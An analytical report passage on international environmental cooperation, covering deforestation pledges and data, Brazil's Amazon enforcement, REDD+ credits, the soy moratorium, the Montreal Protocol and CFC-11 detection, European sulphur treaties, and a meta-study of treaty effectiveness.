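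One way to test the pledge is to compare signatories with non-signatories. Hoppe and Scheewel find large falls in deforestation in some signatories, large rises in a smaller number and little change among non-signatories. This comparison deserves little weight. They list Russia as a non-signatory, but Russia has about a fifth of the world's forests, so the signatories could not hold 90% of them without it. They also think differences between countries depend heavily on who governs them, and the evidence from Brazil supports this.

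### The path to zero

A coalition of research and civil society groups publishes the Forest Declaration Assessment each year. The 2026 edition puts deforestation in 2025 at 7.0 million hectares, 15% less than in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Global deforestation slowed in 2025 but surged in Congo basin*. The coalition measures progress against the 2018 to 2020 average of 8.3 million hectares a year.

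Matson, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Forest Declaration Assessment 2025*, explain how the coalition decides whether the world is on track. They draw a straight line from the baseline to zero in 2030, so the allowed loss shrinks each year by a tenth of the baseline, or 0.83 million hectares. After *t* years it is

allowed loss = 8.3 × (1 − *t*/10)

For 2025, *t* is 5 and the allowed loss is about 4.2 million hectares. The actual loss was about 70% higher. When the coalition says the world is "70% off track", it means this one-year overshoot, not that 70% of the work remains.

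The yearly overshoots since 2020 add up to the accumulated shortfall of 10.7 million hectares, about the area of Iceland. The published totals imply the following split, in millions of hectares.

| | Allowed | Lost | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 24.9 | 32.8 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Total | 29.1 | 39.8 | 10.7 |

From 2021, the year of the Glasgow summit, to 2024, the world lost an average of 8.2 million hectares of forest a year, almost exactly the same as the baseline. The pledge therefore had no visible effect on the global total until 2025.

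The straight line is only a convention. Governments could also reach zero by starting slowly and speeding up, though more forest would be lost on the way. To get from 7.0 million hectares to zero by 2030, they would have to cut annual loss by an average of 1.4 million hectares each year. Annual loss fell by about 1.2 million hectares in 2025, the largest fall since the baseline period. If loss stayed at 7.0 million hectares a year, the shortfall would grow to about 37 million hectares by the end of 2030, roughly the area of Japan.

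Erin Matson, a co-author of the assessment, told journalists that the 2025 figure was "the exception, not a new trajectory". She does not expect a similar fall in 2026, because a very strong El Niño is bringing drought and fire to tropical forests.

### Why published figures disagree

People quote very different numbers for forest loss, and most of the differences come from what each one counts.

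| Measure | Million hectares a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-cover loss, 2025 | 25.5 | Any loss of trees, including fire and logging |
| UN deforestation figure, average 2015–2025 | 10.9 | Forest converted to another use, from national reports |
| Forest Declaration Assessment, 2025 | 7.0 | Lasting, human-caused loss, estimated from satellite images |
| Tropical primary forest loss, 2025 | 4.3 | Loss of mature tropical rainforest, including fire |
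| UN net forest change, average 2015–2025 | 4.1 | Deforestation minus new forest |

The UN's figure of 10.9 million hectares comes from its Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which compiles reports from national governments every five years. The figure is a ten-year average, which explains little of the gap because the satellite-based estimate was also around 8 million hectares for most of that time. Differences in how the two sources define forest explain more of it. The FAO counts land as forest if trees cover at least 10% of it and it is used for forestry or conservation. Global Forest Watch (2026), the monitoring service that supplies the coalition's satellite data, normally requires 30% tree cover for most countries. A farmer who clears sparse woodland may therefore add to the FAO's figure but not to the coalition's.

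Other differences work in the opposite direction. Matson and colleagues count the clearing of primary forest for shifting cultivation, in which farmers move on after a few harvests, because that forest takes decades or centuries to recover. Under the FAO's rules, land where trees are growing back after shifting cultivation can still qualify as forest.

Net forest loss is lower than gross deforestation because countries also gained about 6.8 million hectares of forest a year, partly by planting. Eco-Business' *UN report* notes that net loss has more than halved since 1990. FAO figures show that gross deforestation has also fallen, from 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s. This decline is the best evidence against the view that forest policy has simply failed. But the older national reports are less reliable, and a new plantation does not replace the carbon or wildlife of an old forest.

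### Latin America and the Congo Basin

Most of the recent improvement happened in tropical Latin America and the Caribbean. Deforestation there was 2.5 million hectares in 2025, 33% below the baseline, which implies a baseline of about 3.7 million. The region's decline of 1.2 million hectares is nearly as large as the world's decline of 1.3 million, because rises and falls elsewhere roughly cancelled out.

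Correio do Estado reports that the Congo Basin lost 2.4 million hectares of forest, close to the Latin American total for the first time. Asianet Newsable makes the same comparison for all of tropical Africa, so it is unclear which region the African figure covers. The coalition found no effort in the Congo Basin comparable to Brazil's, according to allAfrica.

Brazil's methods would also be harder to use in the Congo Basin. Los Angeles Times' *Global forest loss fell sharply in 2025 after hitting record high* (2026) reports that cattle ranching and soy are major causes of clearing in Brazil and Bolivia, while people in much of the Congo Basin clear forest for shifting cultivation and wood fuel. A government can fine ranchers or cut off their bank loans, but it can do much less about millions of poor farmers who have no loans and often no other source of food.

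### Brazil's enforcement and its reversals

In 2004, Brazil's government adopted a plan to control deforestation in the Amazon. The national space research institute, INPE, already used satellite images to measure each year's clearing, and it added a faster system, DETER, which flags new clearings within days or weeks. Agents of Ibama, the federal environment agency, travel to the sites, fine the people responsible, seize equipment and ban farming on the cleared land. From 2008, the government also published a list of the municipalities with the worst deforestation, and banks had to check that borrowers in the Amazon complied with environmental rules before lending to them.

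INPE's figures show how much clearing changed under successive governments. Its year runs from August to July.

| Year to July | Amazon cleared (km²) | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,772 | Plan begins under President Lula |
| 2012 | 4,571 | Lowest figure before 2026; Congress loosens the forest law |
| 2018 | 7,536 | Last year before Jair Bolsonaro takes office |
| 2021 | 13,038 | Bolsonaro's government has dropped the plan |
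| 2025 | 5,731 | Lula, back in office since 2023, has revived the plan |
| 2026 | 3,335 | Lowest since measurements began in 1988 |

The last figure is a preliminary estimate. Superinteressante's *Desmatamento na Amazônia e no Cerrado cai para o menor nível* attributes a 60% rise under Bolsonaro to weaker enforcement and punishment. But clearing had already risen by about two-thirds between 2012 and 2018, at first under a president from Lula's own party, so changes of government do not fully explain the increases.

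Prices might also explain some of the fall in deforestation, because soy and beef became less profitable around the time the plan began. To account for this, Burgess, Costa and Olken (2018), in *Wilderness Conservation and the Reach of the State*, compared forest just inside Brazil's Amazon border with forest just outside it. Land and climate are similar on both sides and farmers face the same world prices, but the governments differ. From 2001 to 2005, the Brazilian side lost forest more than three times as fast as the other side. The difference disappeared in 2006, soon after the new policies began, and returned from 2014, as Brazil's economy and its commitment to enforcement both weakened.

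Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, used cloud cover to isolate the effect of enforcement. Clouds blocked the view of DETER's satellites, so agents imposed fewer fines in municipalities that happened to have cloudy years. By comparing later deforestation in more and less cloudy municipalities, the researchers estimated that increasing enforcement by half cuts a municipality's deforestation by about 25%. This is good evidence because farmers do not choose the weather and the researchers could account for its direct effect on farming.

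Studies of the latest fall are not yet available, and the measurements disagree about its timing. Global Forest Watch found that primary forest loss in the Brazilian Amazon, excluding fires, fell by 41% between 2024 and 2025, while INPE recorded only a 12% fall in deforestation. A likely reason is that INPE's 2025 figure stops in July. Its next figure, which covers the rest of the year, fell by 41.8%. INPE also excludes clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares, but this does not explain the difference, since Global Forest Watch still found a 39% fall after excluding small clearings.

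Indonesia went through a similar cycle. It reduced forest loss from 2017 to 2021, which Matson and colleagues credit to a freeze on new palm oil concessions, better fire management and stronger law enforcement. Loss has since risen again.

Such gains depend on the next election. On 25 October 2026, Lula beat Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, with just over 51% of the vote to win another term, according to KJZZ's *Brazil's left-wing President Lula elected for fourth term* (2026). PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled. A swing of less than two percentage points would have elected a candidate whose father had abandoned the plan. In Colombia, where deforestation fell after 2022, a newly elected president has lifted restrictions on mining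 and promised to support more oil and gas extraction.

### Paying countries and projects to keep forest

Tropical countries said at Rio that outsiders should pay to protect forests, and since the late 2000s some have. The general scheme is REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. A government or private project earns money for holding forest clearing below a baseline, the amount that would supposedly have been cleared otherwise.

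Whether the credits represent forest actually saved depends on that baseline. Suppose a developer protects a forest and forecasts that it would have lost 2,000 hectares a year. It loses 500, so the developer sells carbon credits for 1,500 hectares. If similar unprotected forests nearby lost only 700 hectares, the project saved 200, and about 87% of the credits represent no forest saved. A buyer who uses them to justify its own emissions then leaves the climate worse off. Both the developer and buyers who want cheap credits benefit from a high forecast.

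West and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, compared each of 12 projects with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas where past clearing had closely followed that in the project area. They found no significant evidence that the projects had reduced forest loss. The claimed reductions were overstated partly because developers had projected the high clearing rates of the early 2000s into later years, and so were in effect selling credits for reductions that Brazilian government enforcement had achieved across the region.

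In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (2023), West and colleagues extended the method to 26 projects in six countries. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the projects with enough data, only about 6% of the expected credits matched real reductions.

Verra, which certifies most of these credits, objected that the control areas did not reflect the local threats each project faced. Mitchard and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, added that the global satellite data were unsuitable for some of the forests and that the study contained calculation errors. The exact figure of 6% is therefore open to doubt.

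*A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño et al., 2022) reported a more favorable result. It matched 40 projects with similar unprotected forest and found 47% less deforestation in the project areas over the first five years. Both findings can be true, because a project can protect forest and still have an inflated baseline. The project in the example above cut clearing by 29%, from 700 hectares to 500, but sold more than seven times as many credits as it had earned. Verra has since introduced a method that takes baselines from regional data, which gives developers less freedom to choose their own.

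Norway has mostly paid governments directly. In 2008, it promised Brazil up to $1 billion through a new Amazon Fund, depending on how far deforestation fell below the average of an earlier decade. Clearing had already dropped by more than half from its 2004 peak, so the promised money cannot have caused most of that fall. The fund later helped maintain enforcement by paying for vehicles and aircraft that Ibama used for inspections. Norway and Germany suspended support in 2019, after Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that ran the fund, but losing the money did not change his policy. They resumed support in 2023.

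Guyana is a clearer test because Norway's payments began and ended within a few years. *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss and carbon emissions in a high forest cover, low deforestation country* (Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt, 2019) estimated that tree-cover loss was 35% lower from 2010 to 2015 than it would have been without the programme. Loss rose once the payments stopped. Guyana is a small country with little clearing, and $250 million went much further there than it would in Brazil.

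Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility at COP30 in 2025 to pay countries for keeping their forests, without using baselines. The plan is to raise $25 billion from governments and philanthropists and $100 billion from private investors, and invest it all in bonds. After paying investors their interest, the fund would give tropical countries about $4 a year for each hectare of forest still standing. For every hectare cleared, a country would lose the payment for at least 100 hectares. A country with 10 million hectares would earn $40 million a year, but if it cleared 25,000 hectares, it would lose at least $10 million of that.

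The fund's payments would not depend on an estimate of how much forest would have been lost without them, so nobody could profit by inflating that estimate. But the fund would also pay for a lot of forest that was never in danger. Ranchers can often make more from cleared land than the penalty of $400 a hectare, so the scheme would work only if the money, or the threat of losing it, led governments to enforce their laws. At COP30, governments pledged about $6.7 billion, roughly a quarter of what the fund seeks from public and philanthropic sources. That included $3 billion from Norway, on condition that others contributed enough.

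Current funding for forests is small compared with the sums that encourage clearing. Asianet Newsable reports that forests received about $6 billion of climate finance in 2024, or 0.3% of the total. Down To Earth cites a UN figure of $84 billion for sustainable forest management in 2023, which covers far more than climate projects. It puts the estimated need at $300 billion a year by 2030. According to the 2025 assessment, as quoted by Common Dreams, subsidies that harm forests exceed green subsidies by more than 200 to 1.

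### Pressure from buyers

The soy moratorium is the best-studied attempt to protect forest through trade. In 2006, after campaigners threatened boycotts, the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared Amazon land. The cut-off was later changed, so that the ban covered land cleared after July 2008. Traders checked farms against satellite images and the government's land registry, dropped suppliers that broke the rule and let independent auditors review their supplier lists (NewsNation, *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*).

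In the municipalities covered by the Amazon Soy Moratorium, deforestation fell by 69% between 2009 and 2022, while the area planted with soy more than quadrupled, mostly on old cattle pasture. Government enforcement was also cutting deforestation over much of this period, so the 69% does not measure the moratorium's effect. Heilmayr and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tried to isolate that effect by comparing changes in deforestation on land suitable for soy with changes on unsuitable land. They then compared this difference in the Amazon with the same difference in the neighbouring Cerrado savannah, which the moratorium did not cover. They estimated that the moratorium prevented about 18,000 ± 9,000 km² of clearing from 2006 to 2016, a reduction of 35% on land at risk from soy.

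Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, reports the same 35% from a study published in *Science* in July 2026, so the two estimates may not be independent. Clearing from 2007 to 2016 totalled about 75,000 km², roughly 120,000 km² less than if it had stayed at its 1996–2005 average. The 18,000 km² attributed to the moratorium is about a seventh of that reduction. The comparison is rough because the old average is not a reliable guide to what would have happened, but it suggests that the moratorium helped substantially without being the main cause.

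The moratorium has now largely collapsed. Farmers resented it because the traders refused soy from any newly cleared land, even though Brazilian law lets Amazon farmers clear up to 20% of their land. The state of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy producer, withdrew tax benefits from participating companies starting in January 2026. The traders' association and major firms, including Cargill and ADM, left the moratorium that month.

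On 12 August, the Supreme Court upheld the state's power to do this, but also ruled that companies may lawfully make such agreements. Some Brazilian coverage, including Agência Brasil's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* (2026), therefore presented the ruling as a victory for the moratorium. Companies may keep the rule if they accept losing the tax benefits. The head of the traders' association thinks companies are unlikely to return to the moratorium, according to Ámbito's *Alerta ambiental*. The *Science* study estimates that ending it could cause up to 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing over ten years.

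The EU has tried to make this kind of restriction compulsory. Under its 2023 deforestation regulation, companies selling cattle products, soy, palm oil, cocoa, coffee, rubber or wood in the EU must identify the land they came from and show that nobody cleared forest there after 2020. This applies even where the clearing was legal, so governments such as Brazil's and Indonesia's have objected, as they did at Rio, that outsiders are overriding their laws. The rules were due to apply from December 2024. The EU postponed them by a year, and in December 2025 it postponed them by another year, to 30 December 2026 for larger companies and 30 June 2027 for small ones.

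So there are no results to evaluate, though the prospect of the rules may already have had some effect. Brazil's agriculture minister called the low deforestation figures a "passport" for exports to buyers such as the EU (Último Segundo, *Desmatamento cai 41,8% na Amazônia e 23,8% no Cerrado em um ano*, 2026). But the EU's influence as a buyer is limited. China buys more Brazilian soy than anyone else, and traders could comply with the EU's rules by sending soy from old farmland to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

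### How much outsiders contributed

Foreign money and buyers do not seem to have been decisive in Brazil, either when clearing rose or when it fell. Clearing rose by about 60% under Bolsonaro, even though the soy moratorium was in force, Norway and Germany were withholding money, and several European governments were resisting a trade agreement partly because of the Amazon. It then fell by 71% under Lula, before the EU regulation applied, and kept falling in the year the traders left the moratorium.

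Norway's funding and the soy moratorium probably made enforcement easier for governments that already wanted it. Norway helped pay for inspections, and the moratorium gave soy farmers a commercial reason to leave forest standing, which reduced the number of places Ibama had to police. Fear of losing customers may also have made exporters more willing to accept the law. Nobody has measured how much of Brazil's enforcement would have survived without this support, so the support's indirect effect could be larger than the studies of single programmes suggest.

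Free riding between states explains little of this pattern. Brazil cut deforestation sharply twice without waiting for other forest countries to do the same. The reversal came from Brazilians who stood to gain from clearing forest and from a government that sided with them. Legislators in Mato Grosso even penalised companies for a restriction the companies had adopted voluntarily. An international treaty would have faced the same opposition.

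## The ozone treaty: a case that succeeded, and why

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer. Every country has since ratified it, which few treaties achieve, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a news release from the UN's weather agency (WMO). The protocol is usually the first case people cite as evidence that states can solve global problems together.

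Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes sunburn and skin cancer. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s, rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The damage is much the same wherever the CFCs are released. An intact ozone layer is therefore a global public good, and a country can free ride on other countries' cuts in CFCs, as it can with carbon dioxide.

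### How the treaty works

In 1987, developed countries agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. The treaty counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can track it at a few factories and ports without checking every refrigerator. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

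The parties do not need to ratify anything new to tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The change binds every party about six months later. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties have so far tightened schedules by consensus, but a government that objects knows it could lose a vote. At the climate COPs, a few governments can block a decision, as they did in Antalya.

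Parties may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, unless those countries show they comply with its limits. The ban also covers some products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing suppliers and customers.

India and China stayed out at first and asked who would pay for the switch. In 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover extra costs such as converting a refrigerator factory. Developed and developing countries hold equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

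When a country falls behind, the other parties usually offer help before they consider penalties. Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. The parties restricted its CFC exports, donors paid to close the factories that made them, and production stopped by the end of 2000.

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the protocol to cut HFCs by 80% to 85% in stages. Developed countries have until 2036, China and most developing countries until 2045, and a group that includes India and the Gulf states until 2047. From 2033, parties to the amendment may not trade in HFCs with countries outside it.

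WMO counted 164 parties to the Kigali Amendment in 2025 and expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. That estimate assumes that nobody would otherwise have controlled HFCs. The EU had already limited its own use in 2014, so some of the cuts would probably have happened anyway. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from IGSD, an institute that promotes the treaty, gives a larger estimate of 460 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent avoided over four decades. That figure includes savings from more efficient cooling appliances, which the amendment does not require.

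### What happened to the chemicals and the ozone

Governments have phased out more than 99% of the production and consumption of the ozone-depleting substances they agreed to control, according to a WMO release that Carbon News carried. The atmosphere is responding much more slowly, because the main CFCs last 50 to 100 years and old equipment still leaks them. In the Antarctic stratosphere, levels of these substances peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, WMO reports.

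WMO and UNEP publish a scientific assessment every four years. In the 2022 edition, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies continue. These dates are due for revision in the 2026 edition, whose executive summary is out and whose full report will follow at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), an ABC report in The Pulse of NH, puts the recovery of the Antarctic hole "by the 2070s", which could be a later estimate or a looser statement of the 2066 date.

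The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, even though levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had not rebounded. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole covered 27.1 million square kilometres at its widest. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

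The treaty still lets companies make ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, because governments assumed the process would use up nearly all of it. Reimann et al. (2026) find that about 3.6% of production escapes, compared with the 0.5% in the usual projections, and that feedstock production is rising. If this continues, the emissions could delay the recovery of ozone over the mid-latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

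As with Paris, how much of the recovery we can credit to the treaty depends on what would have happened without it. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulates a world in which production grows by 3% a year and two-thirds of the ozone layer is gone by 2065. The simulation assumes no regulation at all, but some governments had acted before the treaty. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden restricted CFCs in aerosol sprays in the late 1970s. World production fell for a few years, then started growing again as other uses expanded. Without the treaty, there would probably have been a patchwork of national limits, and the outcome would have fallen well between the simulated one and what actually happened.

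### The rise in CFC-11 after 2012

The hardest known test of compliance involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Scientists can check such reports because CFC-11 has no natural source and breaks down at a roughly known rate. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, new emissions must have added 50,000 tonnes. Old foam and refrigerators leak some CFC-11, but these emissions should shrink over time.

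*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that the decline in CFC-11 concentrations had slowed by about half after 2012. Changes in air circulation could explain part of the slowdown, but the rest implied that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%. Concentrations had also risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, and measurements in Hawaii suggested a source in eastern Asia. The researchers concluded that someone was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

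*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions to eastern China. The study used measurements from stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island, and weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The origin of the rest of the global rise is unknown, since much of the world has no station close enough to detect a regional source. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11, partly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

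The emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka et al., 2021) estimated a drop of 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, back to about the 2008–2012 average. A companion study by Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. Chinese authorities had inspected foam factories and shut down illegal producers after the first findings, so enforcement probably caused the decline, though air measurements cannot establish this. The other parties did not penalize China.

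The treaty's defenders can fairly call this a success, because a large breach ended within about two years of becoming public. But the breach did not appear in governments' own reports, and outside scientists took about six years to expose it. They could detect it only because the gas stays in the air, where anyone with the right instrument can measure it.

### Competing explanations

At least six features of the ozone problem could explain why states cooperated. Some existed before negotiators met in Montreal. Others resulted partly from the treaty, so they cannot fully explain why governments agreed to it.

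| Possible cause | Before September 1987 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs | Production later spread to more developing countries |
| Substitutes | Available for most sprays, uncertain for cooling and solvents | Companies developed them within a few years |
| Benefits to the United States | Government economists already expected them to exceed the costs | Stronger evidence of harm raised the estimates |
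| Trade measures | None | Part of the treaty |
| Visible harm | Scientists had found the hole but disputed its cause | Measurements tied it to chlorine |
| Industry's position | American companies accepted limits on growth in 1986 | DuPont, the largest producer, backed a phase-out in 1988 |

The American cost-benefit calculation strongly favoured the treaty. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduces estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency, in billions of 1985 dollars.

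| | Under the treaty | If the United States cut alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths over many generations, so the estimate depends heavily on how the economists valued future lives. But even if they overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would still have gained about $116 billion by acting alone, unlike the countries in the two-country table at the start, which each lost by cutting alone.

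But a national benefit is not enough to produce a policy. American chemical companies would have borne the costs, and they feared losing sales to European rivals if the United States acted alone. This was one reason their trade association came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The treaty made the policy acceptable to an industry that could have blocked it.

*There's money in the air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont expected to profit from a ban because it was better placed than its competitors to sell the more expensive substitutes. This may be part of the explanation, but DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In early March 1988 it was still refusing to stop making CFCs. It agreed to stop later that month, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere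 as well. Industry's change of position therefore seems to have been a result of the science and the prospect of regulation as much as a cause of the regulation.

Substitutes are also hard to treat as an independent cause of the treaty's success. Electronics companies had considered CFC-113 almost irreplaceable for cleaning circuit boards. Once they knew that supplies would end, several found within a few years that they could use water-based cleaners or skip the cleaning step. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) gives much of the credit to the treaty's technical panels, where engineers from the affected companies pooled what they had learned. Governments then used the panels' findings to set tighter deadlines.

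Visible harm explains the later deadlines better than it explains the original agreement. British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and it was deepening fast. According to NASA, the lowest reading fell from 194 Dobson units (a measure of how much ozone lies overhead) in 1979 to 124 in 1985. But the cause was still in dispute when governments met in Montreal, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions. Decisive measurements didn't come until weeks after they signed. The hole may still have alarmed the public and put pressure on the negotiators, but they agreed to halve CFCs mainly because of predictions.

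The effect of the trade measures is hard to observe because a threat that works never has to be carried out. China and India joined soon after governments created the fund, when trade restrictions were also starting to take effect, so their decisions cannot show which mattered more. Taiwan is a clearer case. It cannot join UN treaties and received nothing from the fund, yet it followed the phase-out schedule to protect its exports. Taiwan is only one small, trade-dependent economy, but its case suggests that the threat could work without the money.

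The treaty worked much more slowly when substitutes were poor and a well-organised group stood to lose, as with methyl bromide, which farmers used to kill pests in the soil. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but many American growers had no substitute that worked as well. The United States obtained exemptions year after year, and Californian strawberry growers kept using the chemical until 2016.

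But visible harm was evidently not necessary for agreement on HFCs. They don't make a hole in the ozone layer, and most of the benefit of cutting them goes to the rest of the world, as with CO2. The Kyoto Protocol already covered HFCs, but countries could meet its targets by cutting other gases, and developing countries had no limits, so HFC use kept growing. Under the Montreal Protocol, HFCs have their own schedule, a fund and a future trade ban. The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with the support of American manufacturers that sold the replacements. It is impossible to tell from this one comparison whether the treaty's design or the manufacturers' interest mattered more, because governments moved HFCs into the ozone treaty at about the time good replacements became available.

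### Good design or an easy problem

Supporters of the treaty's design point out that the 1987 agreement was too weak to solve the problem, because halving CFCs in developed countries would not have stopped chlorine from rising in the stratosphere. Governments succeeded because the treaty let them tighten the limits as the science and technology improved, and gave reluctant countries reasons to join.

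Sceptics reply that the main polluters would have made deep cuts anyway. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, examined 61 countries and found that by 1989 many had cut CFC emissions further than the treaty then required. Economists would expect a similar pattern if each country had pursued its own interest, so Murdoch and Sandler suggested that the treaty might be more symbolic than cooperative. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the cuts came after the treaty was signed in 1987, and companies that expected stricter limits had reason to start early.

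The two readings fit different countries. The problem was easy for the United States, where the treaty mainly removed a domestic obstacle and made other countries' cuts more likely. It was harder for India and China in 1990, because they used few CFCs, wanted cheap refrigerators and had more urgent uses for their money. They would seem to have had little reason to stop using CFCs by 2010 without the fund or the trade measures. The easy problem probably explains why there was a treaty in 1987, and good design probably explains why it went on to require deep cuts and every country joined. Negotiators working on AI can copy that design, but they cannot recreate a payoff of $65 for every dollar a country spends acting alone.

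### Sulphur in Europe

European governments also complied fully with an agreement on sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, but that treaty seems to have had much less effect. In Helsinki in 1985, about 20 of them promised to cut their sulphur emissions or exports by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. They all did, and together they cut by more than half.

Several countries had planned such cuts before they signed, or were already making them by replacing coal and oil with nuclear power and gas. Britain refused to join, and its emissions fell by about a third anyway. *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) found that members had cut more than non-members, but that the protocol had no detectable effect after accounting for which countries chose to join. Like the easy pieces of music in Downs and colleagues' story about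 the school orchestras, these cuts were not a hard test for the countries that agreed to them.

In Oslo in 1994, governments replaced the flat 30% cut with a separate target for each country, based partly on how much acid its neighbours' soils and lakes could tolerate. In *The Oslo Protocol on sulfur reduction*, Finus and Tjøtta (2003) found that these targets required little or nothing beyond what each government would have chosen by weighing only its own costs and benefits, even though the agreement looks much more demanding than the earlier one. Much of a country's sulphur falls on its own territory, so many governments had good reason to cut emissions without a treaty.

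Levy (1993) is more generous in *European Acid Rain*, arguing that regular meetings where governments had to announce their plans to one another embarrassed some laggards into acting, and that shared research persuaded others that their own forests were at risk. These effects could begin before a country signed anything, and a comparison of members with non-members would then miss them.

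## What statistical studies of treaties find

Measuring a single treaty's effect requires estimating what states would have done without it, and the estimates for ozone and sulphur differ widely. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled statistical studies of many treaties to look for a general pattern. The conclusion in its title is stronger than its evidence on environmental treaties.

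### Pooling the evidence on 53 treaties

In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that statistically estimated the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Of these, 82 studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to pool.

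| Field | Treaties | With enforcement provisions | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Effects in the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No significant effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No significant effect |

The counts come from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, which names Kyoto and the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides among the less successful treaties. Five treaties are a tiny share of the 2,195 environmental treaties and protocols listed on the *Treaties* page of InforMEA, a UN-backed portal. Some later accounts overstate how many treaties the study covered. *Lessons for COP30*, for example, describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly how many treaties exist.

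A finding of "no significant effect" can mean that treaties did nothing or that researchers had too little data to detect an effect. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did.

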